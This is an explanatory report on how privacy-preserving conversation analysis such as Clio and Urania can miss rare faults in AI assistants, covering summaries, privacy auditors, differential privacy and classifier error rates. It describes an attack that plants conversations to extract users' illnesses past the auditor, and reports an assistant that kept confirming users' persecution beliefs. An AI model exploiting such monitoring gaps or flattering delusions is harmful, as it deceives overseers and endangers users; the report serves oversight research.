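A larger sample can bring a group of conversations above a minimum size, but it can't restore details that the summaries leave out. If no summary mentions a fault, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Suppose instead that a fault occurs in one conversation in 20,000 and a tenth of the summaries of those conversations mention it. Only one summary in 200,000 then contains any sign of the fault. Having a 95% chance of collecting 50 such summaries would require about 12.4 million conversations, ten times as many as if every summary mentioned the fault.

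### A fault that disappears from its summary

The extraction prompt that Tamkin and colleagues published limits answers to two English sentences, bans identifying details and all proper nouns, and tells the model to "avoid mentioning Claude/the chatbot". Anthropic's 2026 appendix implies that the current prompts are much the same.

In an invented conversation, a teacher plans a two-night trip to Lisbon for 28 pupils. Over 15 answers, the assistant suggests museums, drafts an itinerary and lists what to pack. In the fourteenth answer it adds up the coach (€1,260), the museum tickets (€224) and the hostel (€1,960), and gives a total of €3,164 instead of €3,444. The fifteenth answer is a letter asking parents for €113 per pupil instead of €123. The teacher thanks the assistant and sends the letter, which leaves the trip €280 short.

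For the request facet, Clio starts the model's answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model completes the sentence. It might write "plan a school trip for a group of pupils, including an itinerary, a budget and a letter to parents". This is accurate, but it leaves out the assistant's addition error. Clio then puts the conversation in a cluster with others about group travel. The cluster's name has to be a command that captures the user's request, such as "Plan school trips and group travel", so it would not mention the error even if every conversation in the cluster contained a wrong total.

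The people who checked Clio's summaries judged whether each one "accurately reflects the exchange", so they would probably have passed this summary. The published 93% accuracy for ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to how often summaries preserve a fault.

### What each instruction removes

Because the question is about the user's request, the answers leave out most of the assistant's behaviour regardless of the other instructions. The instruction to avoid mentioning the chatbot seems to be about style, since it comes right after a ban on openings such as "Based on the conversation...", and one of the prompt's sample answers mentions that the AI system refused. But a model that takes it literally may leave out what the assistant did, so an analyst who writes an open-ended question about the assistant should probably delete the instruction.

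Short summaries hide odd wording because the summarising model describes the request in its own words. If an update made the assistant call every museum "a luminous tapestry", the summary of the school trip would stay the same, and so would the conversation's cluster. Summaries hide new formatting too. The assistant could turn the packing list into a table, or add six bold headings to the letter to parents, without changing the summary.

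Descriptions sometimes keep distinctive wording that many conversations share. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London linked a cluster to an open-source project because descriptions can repeat phrases that are unique to a tool. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions so that they keep less of this wording. That would make such tools harder to identify, but it would also make it harder to recognise a fault by a recurring phrase.

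The rule that summaries must be in English hides a switch of language. If the assistant wrote one paragraph of the parents' letter in Portuguese, the summary would probably not mention it. Clio's language facet might also miss it, because it records the "main languages" of the whole conversation. Even if it recorded "English; Portuguese", the analyst couldn't distinguish the fault from a translation the user had requested. To find this fault, the analyst would have to ask whether the assistant used a language that the user had neither written in nor requested.

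The ban on proper nouns hides changes that concern one person, organisation or country. Suppose a cluster contains 2,000 requests to assess a country's economy, spread evenly over 50 countries, and the assistant's assessment is harsh in 5% of them. After an update, it is harsh in 45% of the assessments of one country. Without names, the analyst can see only that the rate for the whole cluster rose from 5% to 5.8% (z = 1.1), which could easily be chance. An analyst who had the names could see that harsh assessments of that country rose from 2 out of 40 to 18 out of 40 (z = 4.1). A large enough sample would confirm the rise in the cluster, but wouldn't show which country was responsible.

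A multiple-choice question would record the country, because Clio bans proper nouns only in open-ended answers. The language facet already produces proper nouns such as "Arabic". But 40 conversations per country would still fall below a minimum group size of 50.

### Long conversations

Two-sentence summaries leave out far more of a long conversation than of a short one. Tamkin and colleagues' cost estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and a summary of 100 tokens. The summary of a 20,000-token conversation is still limited to two sentences.

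Reviewers who manually checked Clio's summaries found only about nine inaccurate ones, and the main failure was omitting requests. They also noticed that the summaries usually focused on the more harmful requests, if there were any. If the teacher had also asked how to make fireworks for the last evening, the summary might have mentioned only the fireworks, and the conversation would then have been outside the travel cluster.

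This preference for alarming subjects is useful for finding misuse but can distort a comparison between two periods. If people have longer conversations with a new model, the summaries will probably leave out more requests. Subjects that tend to come up alongside more alarming ones would then seem less common, even if people asked about them as often as before.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that the summarising model may also invent details, misread slang or miss sarcasm. A user who replies "brilliant, thanks" to a useless answer is clearly signalling a fault, but the summary may describe the user as satisfied.

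### Asking about the fault directly

An analyst who suspected that the update had made the assistant worse at arithmetic could add a facet: "Does any of the assistant's answers contain an arithmetic error? Answer yes, no or no arithmetic." For the school trip, the correct answer is "yes". That answer reveals nothing about the teacher, and the two-sentence limit doesn't matter. The analyst could count the errors across all clusters, so wrong totals in tax returns and recipes would add to the evidence from school trips.

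The model that reads the transcript still has to detect the error, and it might make the same mistake as the assistant. Analysts can sometimes check its labels against another record. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels with data that the software had recorded automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes in that data. This gives some support to the labels, but a change to a file is much easier to recognise than a wrong total, and the figure doesn't show how many code changes the labels missed.

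The facet also works only if somebody thinks to ask about arithmetic. An open-ended question about what went wrong could catch the error anyway, with an answer such as "The total cost of a group trip was too low, and the user did not notice." But the answer would again have to fit into two sentences. If the assistant had also recommended a museum that had closed, the model writing the answer might mention only the museum. The embedding might also place the answer with other travel problems instead of with other wrong totals.

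### Privacy and brevity

Some of these losses would occur in any system that reduces a conversation to a sentence or two about the user's request. The table shows what would happen to each example if the developer dropped the bans on proper nouns and identifying details but kept the rest of the prompt.

| Change in the assistant's answers | Why the request summary loses it | Effect of allowing names and identifying details |
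|---|---|---|
| Recurring odd phrase | The question is about the request, and the summary uses other words | Little or none |
| Switch of language | The question is about the request, and the summary is in English | Little or none |
| New formatting | The question is about the request | None |
| Wrong total late in a long conversation | The question is about the request, and the summary is short | Little or none |
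| Bias about one country | The question is about the request, and the summary omits names | The country may appear, but probably not the bias |

A developer with no privacy concerns would still miss most of the same faults, because it would want summaries in English, and short ones take less compute to produce and are probably easier to cluster. The losses from redaction and from short summaries overlap, since a short summary also protects users by leaving out details that might identify them.

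A developer could measure what redaction hides by adding known faults to some WildChat conversations, summarising all the conversations with and without the privacy instructions, and counting how many faults each set of summaries preserved. Tamkin and colleagues do not report such a test.

Removing the later privacy steps would not restore details missing from the summaries. For its safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy auditor, but Tamkin and colleagues mention no change to the extraction prompt. The school trip would presumably still be in a cluster about travel. A few authorised staff can open the conversations behind a cluster, but they would need a reason to look at this one.

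### Clusters that the auditor removes

The privacy auditor rates each cluster's name and description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contains no identifying details). A rating of 2 means the text could identify a particular company, website, community or school. Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2, however many conversations they contain. A larger sample could make this loss worse, because Clio would divide it into more and narrower clusters, which tend to have more specific descriptions.

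Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may keep Clio from identifying important clusters, including discussions of some public figures or organisations. Suppose that, after an update, the assistant starts telling people that a large charity has closed. If the cluster's description includes the charity's name, the auditor may remove the cluster. If the summaries omit the name, the conversations will probably be grouped with others about charities in general. In both cases, the analyst would miss the fault.

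Famous people may be an exception. The auditor is instructed to give the lowest rating to text that contains names, but in one of the examples, a description of questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris is rated 5. If a president's name got past the extraction prompt, a cluster about the president might therefore be kept, while one about a local councillor would be removed.

The auditor probably removes few clusters from ordinary traffic. In a test on 5,000 conversations, almost all cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower, so the auditor would have removed nothing. Earlier steps had already removed most of the identifying detail. But 5,000 conversations produce few clusters, and the test doesn't show what happens to clusters about particular organisations.

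People can remove clusters too. Anthropic staff reviewed every open-ended cluster before the company shared the results of its 2026 studies with outside researchers. They removed or redacted 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. These clusters were larger than average, containing 4.3%, 3.9% and 3.0% of the conversations respectively. Staff also withheld the badly worded question from Oxford, which is not counted in the 3.3%.

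Among the clusters that described misuse, Anthropic's staff redacted only those that described how users had got around the safeguards. If an update made a safeguard easier to evade, outside researchers could lose the evidence of how people were doing it. Anthropic's staff would still have that evidence because, according to Anthropic (2026), the company passes such results to its safeguards team. The company also told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

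### Conversations that never enter the sample

Tamkin and colleagues published results only for users of the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. These results exclude companies on the Team and Enterprise plans and all customers of the API, which lets other software send requests to Claude. The 2026 studies with outside researchers also excluded these customers, and their Claude Code sample contained only users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. If an update caused errors only when a company's software sent Claude thousands of invoices, neither set of results would show it.

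Some exclusions have since ended. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, now includes data from direct API customers. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about transcripts from both Claude.ai and the API. The 2024 version of Clio could not analyse conversations by location, a precaution against misuse. The Economic Index now compares countries and US states, so a change confined to one country would be easier to find today.

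Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. Clio cannot analyse these accounts, so it would miss a change that affected only them. Such agreements appeal especially to regulated industries such as banking and healthcare, so the data may under-represent faults in specialised financial or medical work.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, even when customers reach those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Customers can still use older models without retention, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary option for eligible customers to do the same with some of the newest models. The rule's stated purpose is to detect misuse, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic studies these conversations for changes in behaviour. Anthropic deletes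 most of them after the retention period, so an analyst who hears of a fault two months after an update may have nothing left to compare.

For customers who object to this retention, Anthropic is introducing a system that can store the data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated software will search the data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber weapons, and send any warnings to the customer. A wrong total in a budget would not trigger a warning. A bank could compare its stored conversations from before and after an update, and its staff might be allowed to read them, but without other companies' conversations it couldn't tell whether a fault was widespread.

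## How well the privacy protections hold, and what differential privacy costs

Minimum group sizes, short summaries and redaction are meant to keep users' private details out of the results, but they also make faults harder to find. Researchers have tested how well these measures protect privacy, both in ordinary runs and against a deliberate attack.

### Private details in ordinary runs

Tamkin and colleagues also had the privacy auditor rate the earlier stages of their Clio test run on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries got a failing score of 1 or 2, but none of the cluster descriptions did.

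Summarising accounts for most of the improvement in privacy. The test doesn't show how much the minimum group size added, because Clio also tells the model that names the clusters to leave out private details. A developer considering lowering the minimum would need to know this.

At about 100 conversations per cluster, the run would also have produced only about 50 clusters. Even if 6% of clusters leaked private details, a sample of 50 would contain no leaks about one time in twenty.

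These results also depend on the auditor's accuracy. To test it, the team inserted invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into about half of a set of harmless cluster descriptions. The auditor classified 98% of the 1,237 descriptions correctly.

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured leaks without relying on an auditor, using 3,000 invented conversations, many of them planted with a unique string such as a made-up email address. Software grouped the conversations with k-means and described each cluster by quoting from them. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had descriptions that repeated at least one. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. With these protections, none of the planted strings leaked, but the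 number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

The 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similar share of the conversations. That is a small loss for a study of common uses, but a new fault is likely to start in a small cluster.

Clio doesn't quote conversations, so it should leak far less often than this. The benchmark is more useful as evidence that a minimum group size is not enough by itself. At least 28 of the 50 leaking clusters had 25 or more conversations, so the minimum would not have removed them. The strings were easy to delete because their format was known, but the software would have missed an identifying remark in ordinary words.

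### An attack on a copy of Clio

In ordinary runs, private details can only leak by accident. Annamalai and colleagues tested what a determined attacker could learn. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it real conversations from WildChat mixed with invented medical ones. The attacker tried to find out each target's illness by adding conversations to the system and reading the cluster descriptions, already knowing the target's age, gender and at least one symptom.

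In a run on 1,000 conversations with Claude models, an attacker who knew one symptom named the right illness for 39% of the targets. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right for 22%. The attacker could also tell which answers to trust, because every answer was correct when a cluster description revealed an illness.

Larger runs protected the targets better. An attacker who knew five symptoms recovered the illness of 26% of the targets from a run on 1,000 conversations, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000. There were only 100 targets, so 2% means two people, and the true rate could plausibly be several times higher or lower. Anthropic's overview of Claude use in 2024 covered ten times as many conversations as the largest run, so it would probably have been even harder to attack.

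The auditor would have removed none of the 163 clusters that revealed a target's illness across the study's four families of models. It gave more than half of them the top rating of 5, on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common details. But someone who already knew those details could use them to identify the target. The auditor's 98% accuracy came from a test with more obvious private details, which probably explains the difference.

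Some of the private information remained after the first step. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries mentioned the illness in 49% of the medical conversations and the patient's age in 22%. Stricter redaction could remove the age with little loss, but removing mentions of the illness would make it much harder to notice that an update had worsened the assistant's advice about it.

### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

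Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the weakness. Anthropic commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio.

Anthropic addressed the risk of planted conversations more fully in August 2026, when it published the results of its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. In the appendix, it described planting conversations as possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and get past automated and human review.

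Privacy specialists at Imperial College London audited the pilot with two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They worked from the finished clusters and failed to identify anyone. This is good evidence that those clusters are safe to publish, but the specialists did not test what an attacker could achieve by adding conversations during the sampling period. Annamalai and colleagues criticise the audit for this omission, pointing out that outside researchers know a study's design in advance and their acquaintances may too.

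An attack on the real system would certainly be harder than one on a local copy. But the auditor caught none of the 163 leaks, so Anthropic's argument depends on how hard it is to plant enough conversations.

The results of an update check can also stay inside the company, so an attacker would first have to obtain them. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant who writes as Ted suggested that Clio might not need formal guarantees for this reason, but that Anthropic should have explained this instead of presenting the design as safe in itself. He wrote this before Anthropic publicly released the clusters from the pilot.

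### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from a published result, even if they already know a lot. Exact counts don't give this protection. If the number of conversations about bankruptcy falls from 61 to 60 when one customer's data leaves the sample, anyone who knows which customer it was learns that this person had a conversation about bankruptcy.

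The solution is to add randomness, so that the result would have been almost as likely without that customer. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A program M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 1, the factor is 2.7, and if ε is 5, it is about 150. The second parameter, δ, allows for a very small probability, such as one in a million, that the result reveals more than this.

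The program can add random noise to a count from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. One conversation changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough to hide the change.

Anything computed only from a differentially private result is also differentially private, so a system like Clio can have a model turn noisy counts into a readable report without weakening the guarantee. But if the developer publishes several results from the same data, their values of ε add up.

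### How Urania works

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system similar to Clio that has a formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues had decided against one for Clio because formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text. Urania avoids this problem by writing its descriptions from keywords.

Urania summarises and embeds the conversations as Clio does. A private version of k-means then computes the cluster centres so that no single conversation can influence them much. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps these assignments secret. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum.

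For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes a description of the cluster from these keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out private details.

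If the noise makes an empty cluster appear to meet the minimum size, Urania gives it random keywords, and the model describes a topic that may not exist.

### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its descriptions with those of a simplified Clio without a formal privacy guarantee. The table shows the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The total ε includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

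| Total ε | Centres | Keyword counts | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 91% |
| 17 | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 14 | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting, with a total ε of 5, gives a weak privacy guarantee, and it loses more than nine in ten topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest.

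Liu and colleagues mainly blame the private version of k-means. With a smaller ε, it finds fewer usable centres and places many centres poorly, some so far from any conversation that their clusters stay empty. Between the two loosest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically drops certain types of conversation, though they could not tell which. An analyst looking for rare faults would want to know whether it drops rare topics first.

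Other measures of quality barely changed across settings. The similarity between Urania's descriptions and the nearest ones from the simplified Clio stayed about the same, and a model comparing the two preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But these measures only cover the descriptions that Urania produced. A system that described the 300 most common topics well and missed the rest could score highly on both, so they are of little use for judging whether a system would detect a rare change.

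A large ε may still offer some practical protection. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania built with Claude models, 65% of the attacker's confident answers were correct at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25, compared with 100% for Clio. The formal guarantee means almost nothing at these values, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, but the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. With another family of models, however, every confident answer was still correct at ε = 50.

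### Adding noise to a rare fault

Noise distorts a comparison much less if the fault already has its own cluster. In the earlier example, a sample contains 20 cases before an update and 50 after it. If each user contributes at most one conversation across both samples, then at ε = 1 the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the noise in the difference of 30 has a standard deviation of 2.

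The number of cases also varies by chance, which gives the difference a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. Adding the noise raises this to √(70 + 4), or about 8.6. The typical z falls from 3.6 to 3.5, so the noise has almost no effect.

Differential privacy makes a change much harder to detect if users can contribute many conversations and the guarantee has to cover all of them. With up to ten per user, the program has to add ten times as much noise. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of 20, and the typical z is 30 / √(70 + 400), or about 1.4. The table shows the typical z for other values of ε.

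| ε | One conversation per user | Up to ten per user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

A larger sample can make up for the noise, because the counts grow while the noise stays the same. With up to ten conversations per user and ε = 1, a sample three times as large would bring z back to about 3.6.

Keeping only one conversation per account would also avoid the extra noise, and it would discard few conversations if most accounts appear only once in the sample.

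### A noisy threshold instead of a fixed minimum

A differentially private system can sometimes show smaller groups than a fixed minimum allows. Suppose the system publishes a cluster only if its noisy count is above a threshold T. A cluster that contains a single conversation must then have almost no chance of appearing, because its appearance would reveal that the conversation exists. With Laplace noise, the chance is ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

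T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, T is about 14.

With this threshold, the cluster in the example would appear about 90% of the time before the update and almost always after it. The analyst would usually have slightly noisy counts for both periods, whereas a fixed minimum of 50 would give only one count or none.

This again assumes one conversation per user. If a user can contribute ten, the threshold rises to about 155, so the system would hide more than a fixed minimum of 50 does.

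The lower threshold also protects small groups less. Differential privacy protects individuals, and its guarantee weakens as the group gets larger. For 15 people at ε = 1, it allows their data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e¹⁵, or more than three million. If each employee of a 15-person business had one conversation about the same unusual subject, their cluster would appear about four times in five. Tamkin and colleagues count details about such a business as private, so a developer who agrees would still need another safeguard.

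### Finding the fault in the first place

The calculations above start with a cluster that contains only conversations that show the fault. Getting such a cluster is probably the hardest part. A private clustering method has to limit each conversation's influence on the result, which makes it hard for 50 unusual conversations in a million to get a cluster centre of their own.

If the fault's cases don't get their own cluster, they join a larger one, and stronger privacy makes those clusters larger. Suppose Urania divided a million conversations into 3,700 clusters, the number it produced at its loosest privacy setting. An average cluster would hold about 270 conversations, and if the fault's cases joined it, their increase from 20 to 50 would give a z of about 1.2. With 300 clusters, the number at the strictest setting, the average cluster would hold about 3,300 conversations and z would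 be only 0.4. These figures don't include any noise in the counts.

Noise in the keyword counts can also hide a fault. Because each conversation can add to five keyword counts, the noise in each count at the strictest setting has a standard deviation of about 7. Among 200 keywords that appear in none of the sampled conversations, the highest noisy count would typically be about 25, so a keyword that appeared in 15 conversations could easily rank below some that appeared in none.

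The keyword list may have no word for a new behaviour. If the list contains "travel", "budget" and "school" but nothing about wrong totals, errors like the one in the school trip example cannot appear in a description. In Urania's tests, the share of topics found ranged from 45% to 59% depending on how the team had built the list, at the same privacy setting for the centres and keyword counts.

Urania can build a keyword list from the private conversations. A model suggests keywords for each conversation, and Urania keeps those that enough conversations share, which also requires a noisy threshold. If the model can suggest five keywords per conversation, a new keyword would have to come up in about 70 conversations at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so the 50 cases in the example would not be enough. A model then cuts the list from several thousand keywords to about 200, which would probably remove most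 of the rare ones. Liu and colleagues list keeping the keywords up to date as an open problem.

A developer can avoid the drawbacks of private clustering by deciding beforehand what to count. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system that uses a fixed list of concepts chosen without looking at the private data. For each text, the system divides one point among a few concepts. It then totals the points for each concept, adds noise to the totals and publishes the largest ones, and a model uses these to write a report.

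Fixed concepts, like other predefined labels, are easier to compare between periods than Urania's clusters, but they miss behaviour that nobody expected. They would suit questions such as whether the assistant refused or made an arithmetic error. Razeghi tested the system on consumer complaints and on reviews of products and restaurants, so it is unclear how well it would work on conversations with an AI assistant.

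### People who return every week

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting users with several conversations to future work. Someone who discusses a divorce in 20 conversations therefore gets much weaker protection than someone who discusses it in only one.

Razeghi's system limits each user's total instead. If the limit is 5 points and someone has 30 conversations worth one point each, the system divides all that person's points by six. The amount of noise then depends on the limit rather than on how much the most active user writes. But a fault that mainly affects heavy users will look smaller than it is. In the earlier example of 30 people with 100 faulty conversations each, the 3,000 cases would count as at most 150.

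Repeated checks cause a similar problem for a guarantee that covers each person, because someone who uses the assistant every week is in every sample. They don't weaken a guarantee that covers single conversations, since a conversation normally belongs to only one week. For a person in all 52 weekly samples, results at ε = 1 add up to a total ε of 52. To keep the yearly total at 1, each week's ε would have to be about 0.02. Even with one conversation per user each week, the typical z for the fault would then be only 0.3. More exact ways of adding up the privacy loss could reduce the noise, but probably not by enough to make the change visible.

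Random sampling helps more. If each account has a 1% chance of being in a week's sample, and nobody outside the company learns which accounts are in it, an ε of 1 for the sample corresponds to ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017, for the whole population. Over 52 weeks, this adds up to about 0.9. But collecting a million accounts a week at a 1% sampling rate would require about 100 million users. A new or specialised product would have to sample a much larger share of its users, which would give them less protection.

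If the developer clusters conversations from before and after an update together, and reuses the same baseline for later updates, the privacy loss for the baseline conversations adds up. If the developer instead keeps the cluster centres fixed, it can publish noisy counts for the baseline once and compare every later week with them, with no further privacy loss for the people in the baseline.

Anthropic doesn't think combining several of its studies would be an effective way to identify users, because each study has its own random sample and time period. It says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on the same sample or supported research that followed users over time. Comparing the same accounts before and after an update would involve following users over time.

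## How to find rare changes while limiting access

Minimum group sizes hide rare faults, but lowering them for everyone would expose more private details to more staff. A developer can instead remove irrelevant conversations before clustering, give a few people fuller access, count known faults directly, use people's reports, or draw more of the sample from small groups.

### Screening before clustering

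Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations show a certain behaviour. Before clustering, the analyst screens all of them with a yes-or-no question about that behaviour. If the screen catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, about 10,090 conversations remain. Ninety of these are real cases, so the behaviour's share rises from 0.001% to about 0.9%.

After screening, the unusual conversations are more likely to form their own cluster. If k-means divided all 10 million conversations into 5,000 clusters, each would hold 2,000 on average, and the unusual conversations would probably end up in a larger cluster. The screened sample needs only about 100 clusters of 100 conversations, which lowers the z required by the Bonferroni correction from 4.4 to about 3.5. But conversations that the screen flags by mistake tend to resemble the real cases, so some of them will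 probably end up in the same cluster.

Screening doesn't add cases, so it can't replace a large sample. In the earlier example, a fault rises from 20 to 50 cases in a million conversations. A screen that catches 90% would find 18 and 45, both below a minimum of 50. With 10 million conversations from each period, it would find 180 and 450. Most flagged conversations would be false alarms, so the total would rise only from about 10,180 to 10,450 (z = 1.9). If the real cases had their own cluster, the increase would be clear (z = 10.8).

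At the 2024 prices, screening 10 million conversations would cost about $3,300, and a full Clio run on all of them about $4,900. Screening saves more when the developer then uses an expensive model on the few conversations that remain. Sharma and colleagues had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 remove conversations with almost no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest and described the behaviour it found. In a check, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

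The 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality formed 132 clusters of about 55 each on average. In one cluster, the assistant kept confirming users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. If the team had clustered all the conversations by topic, these cases might have ended up among family quarrels and office disputes.

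Like a predefined label, a screen needs a description of what to look for, so it can help find suspected changes but not wholly unexpected ones. A broader question, such as whether the user seems dissatisfied, would let through many more conversations and still miss the one with the teacher whose budget was wrong, because the teacher thanked the assistant.

Clustering the flagged conversations can reveal unexpected behaviour close to what the analyst was looking for. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated the assistant as an authority over them. Some of the conversations showed the reverse, with users making the assistant call them "Master".

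### Fuller access for a few people

Clio's safety runs, which only a few authorised staff can see, have no minimum group size or privacy auditor. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic can also link the results to individual accounts, so that it can identify and act against those that break its rules. In one case, several accounts produced a large amount of traffic because they were reselling access to Claude. A minimum of 50 accounts would have hidden a group that small, however many conversations it had.

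The same access could help find faults in a model. A run without minimums could show the 3,000 faulty conversations from 30 accounts in the earlier example, if the summaries mentioned the fault. Authorised staff could also open some of the conversations to check whether the cluster's description was accurate.

The objection is that a description of three people's conversations, linked to their accounts, is not much more private than the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse of such a system could interfere with privacy or civil liberties, and that some users may find its existence invasive.

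They describe several safeguards besides the limits on access:

- Clio collects only the data it needs, such as summaries instead of full conversations, and Anthropic limits how long it keeps data.
- Anthropic regularly audits the privacy protections.
- Designated staff review flagged conversations by hand in a secure environment.
- Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of clusters alone.
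- Anthropic disclosed that the system exists, and it changed the design after consulting civil society groups.

Most of these are company policies, which users can't easily check and the company could change. Anthropic also designed the safety runs mainly to catch people who break its rules, and a spammer has a weaker claim to privacy than a teacher who received a wrong total. Fuller access is therefore easier to justify for a severe fault, or for a short time after a risky launch, than for routine checks.

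A developer could also drop the minimum cluster sizes without linking the results to accounts. It needs to see small clusters to find a fault in the model, but it rarely needs to know whose conversations they contain. It would need the link if it had to warn people who had received dangerous advice.

### Counting known faults

If a developer knows which fault to look for, a model can classify every conversation in a very large sample and report only how many show the fault. This requires no clusters or descriptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives such estimates for signs of three kinds of distress in ChatGPT conversations.

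| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI counts only explicit signs of suicide risk when it reports the share of users, but it also counts implicit signs when it reports the share of messages. It warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the figures significantly.

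The main reason is false alarms. Let θ be the true share of conversations with the fault, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the fault occurs in 100 conversations per million, r is 90% and f is 0.01%. In a million conversations, the classifier would flag 90 real cases and about 100 false ones. More than half of its flags would be wrong, even though its specificity, the share of unaffected conversations it correctly clears, is 99.99%. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which examines estimates of prevalence from imperfect tests, treats specificity as the limiting factor when a condition is rare.

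False alarms also make a change look smaller. If the fault doubled to 200 per million, the number of flags would rise from 190 to 280, or by only 47%. The developer can recover the true rates by rearranging the formula:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

This gives 100 and 200 per million again. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate every day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies this correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

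Estimating f is difficult. If people checked 10,000 ordinary conversations and found one false flag, the true f could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 560 per million. With 190 flags per million, the number of real cases per million could then be anywhere from zero to about 210. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore includes the uncertainty about r and f in the margin of error, and proposes a way to choose which examples to check that narrows this margin.

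Correcting both sides of a comparison may still leave it inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates for two test conditions separately and found that, after accounting for uncertainty, the difference between them could have been zero.

A stronger model or authorised staff could recheck the flagged conversations, which takes less work because there are only 190 per million. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, its system labels the same content again, and experts check the items that affect the estimate most before the company accepts the change as real.

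If f stays the same, it cancels out when the developer subtracts one period's rate from the other's. But an update can change f, for instance by making the assistant's harmless answers look more like faulty ones. If f rose from 100 to 120 per million, the 20 extra flags per million would look like a 22% increase in the fault. The developer therefore has to measure f for both versions of the model.

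OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced inadequate answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. This figure is less sensitive to conversations wrongly flagged as showing distress. If half of the flagged conversations were ordinary ones that both versions answered well, each version's rate of inadequate answers would be halved, but the percentage reduction would be the same. Mistakes in judging the answers could still distort the figure. Even the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

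Clusters can help a developer find a classifier's systematic mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues used 500,000 conversations to compare how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with how concerning Claude rated the cluster. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often flagged harmless job application advice and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Repeating this comparison after an update could show whether the classifiers now make different mistakes.

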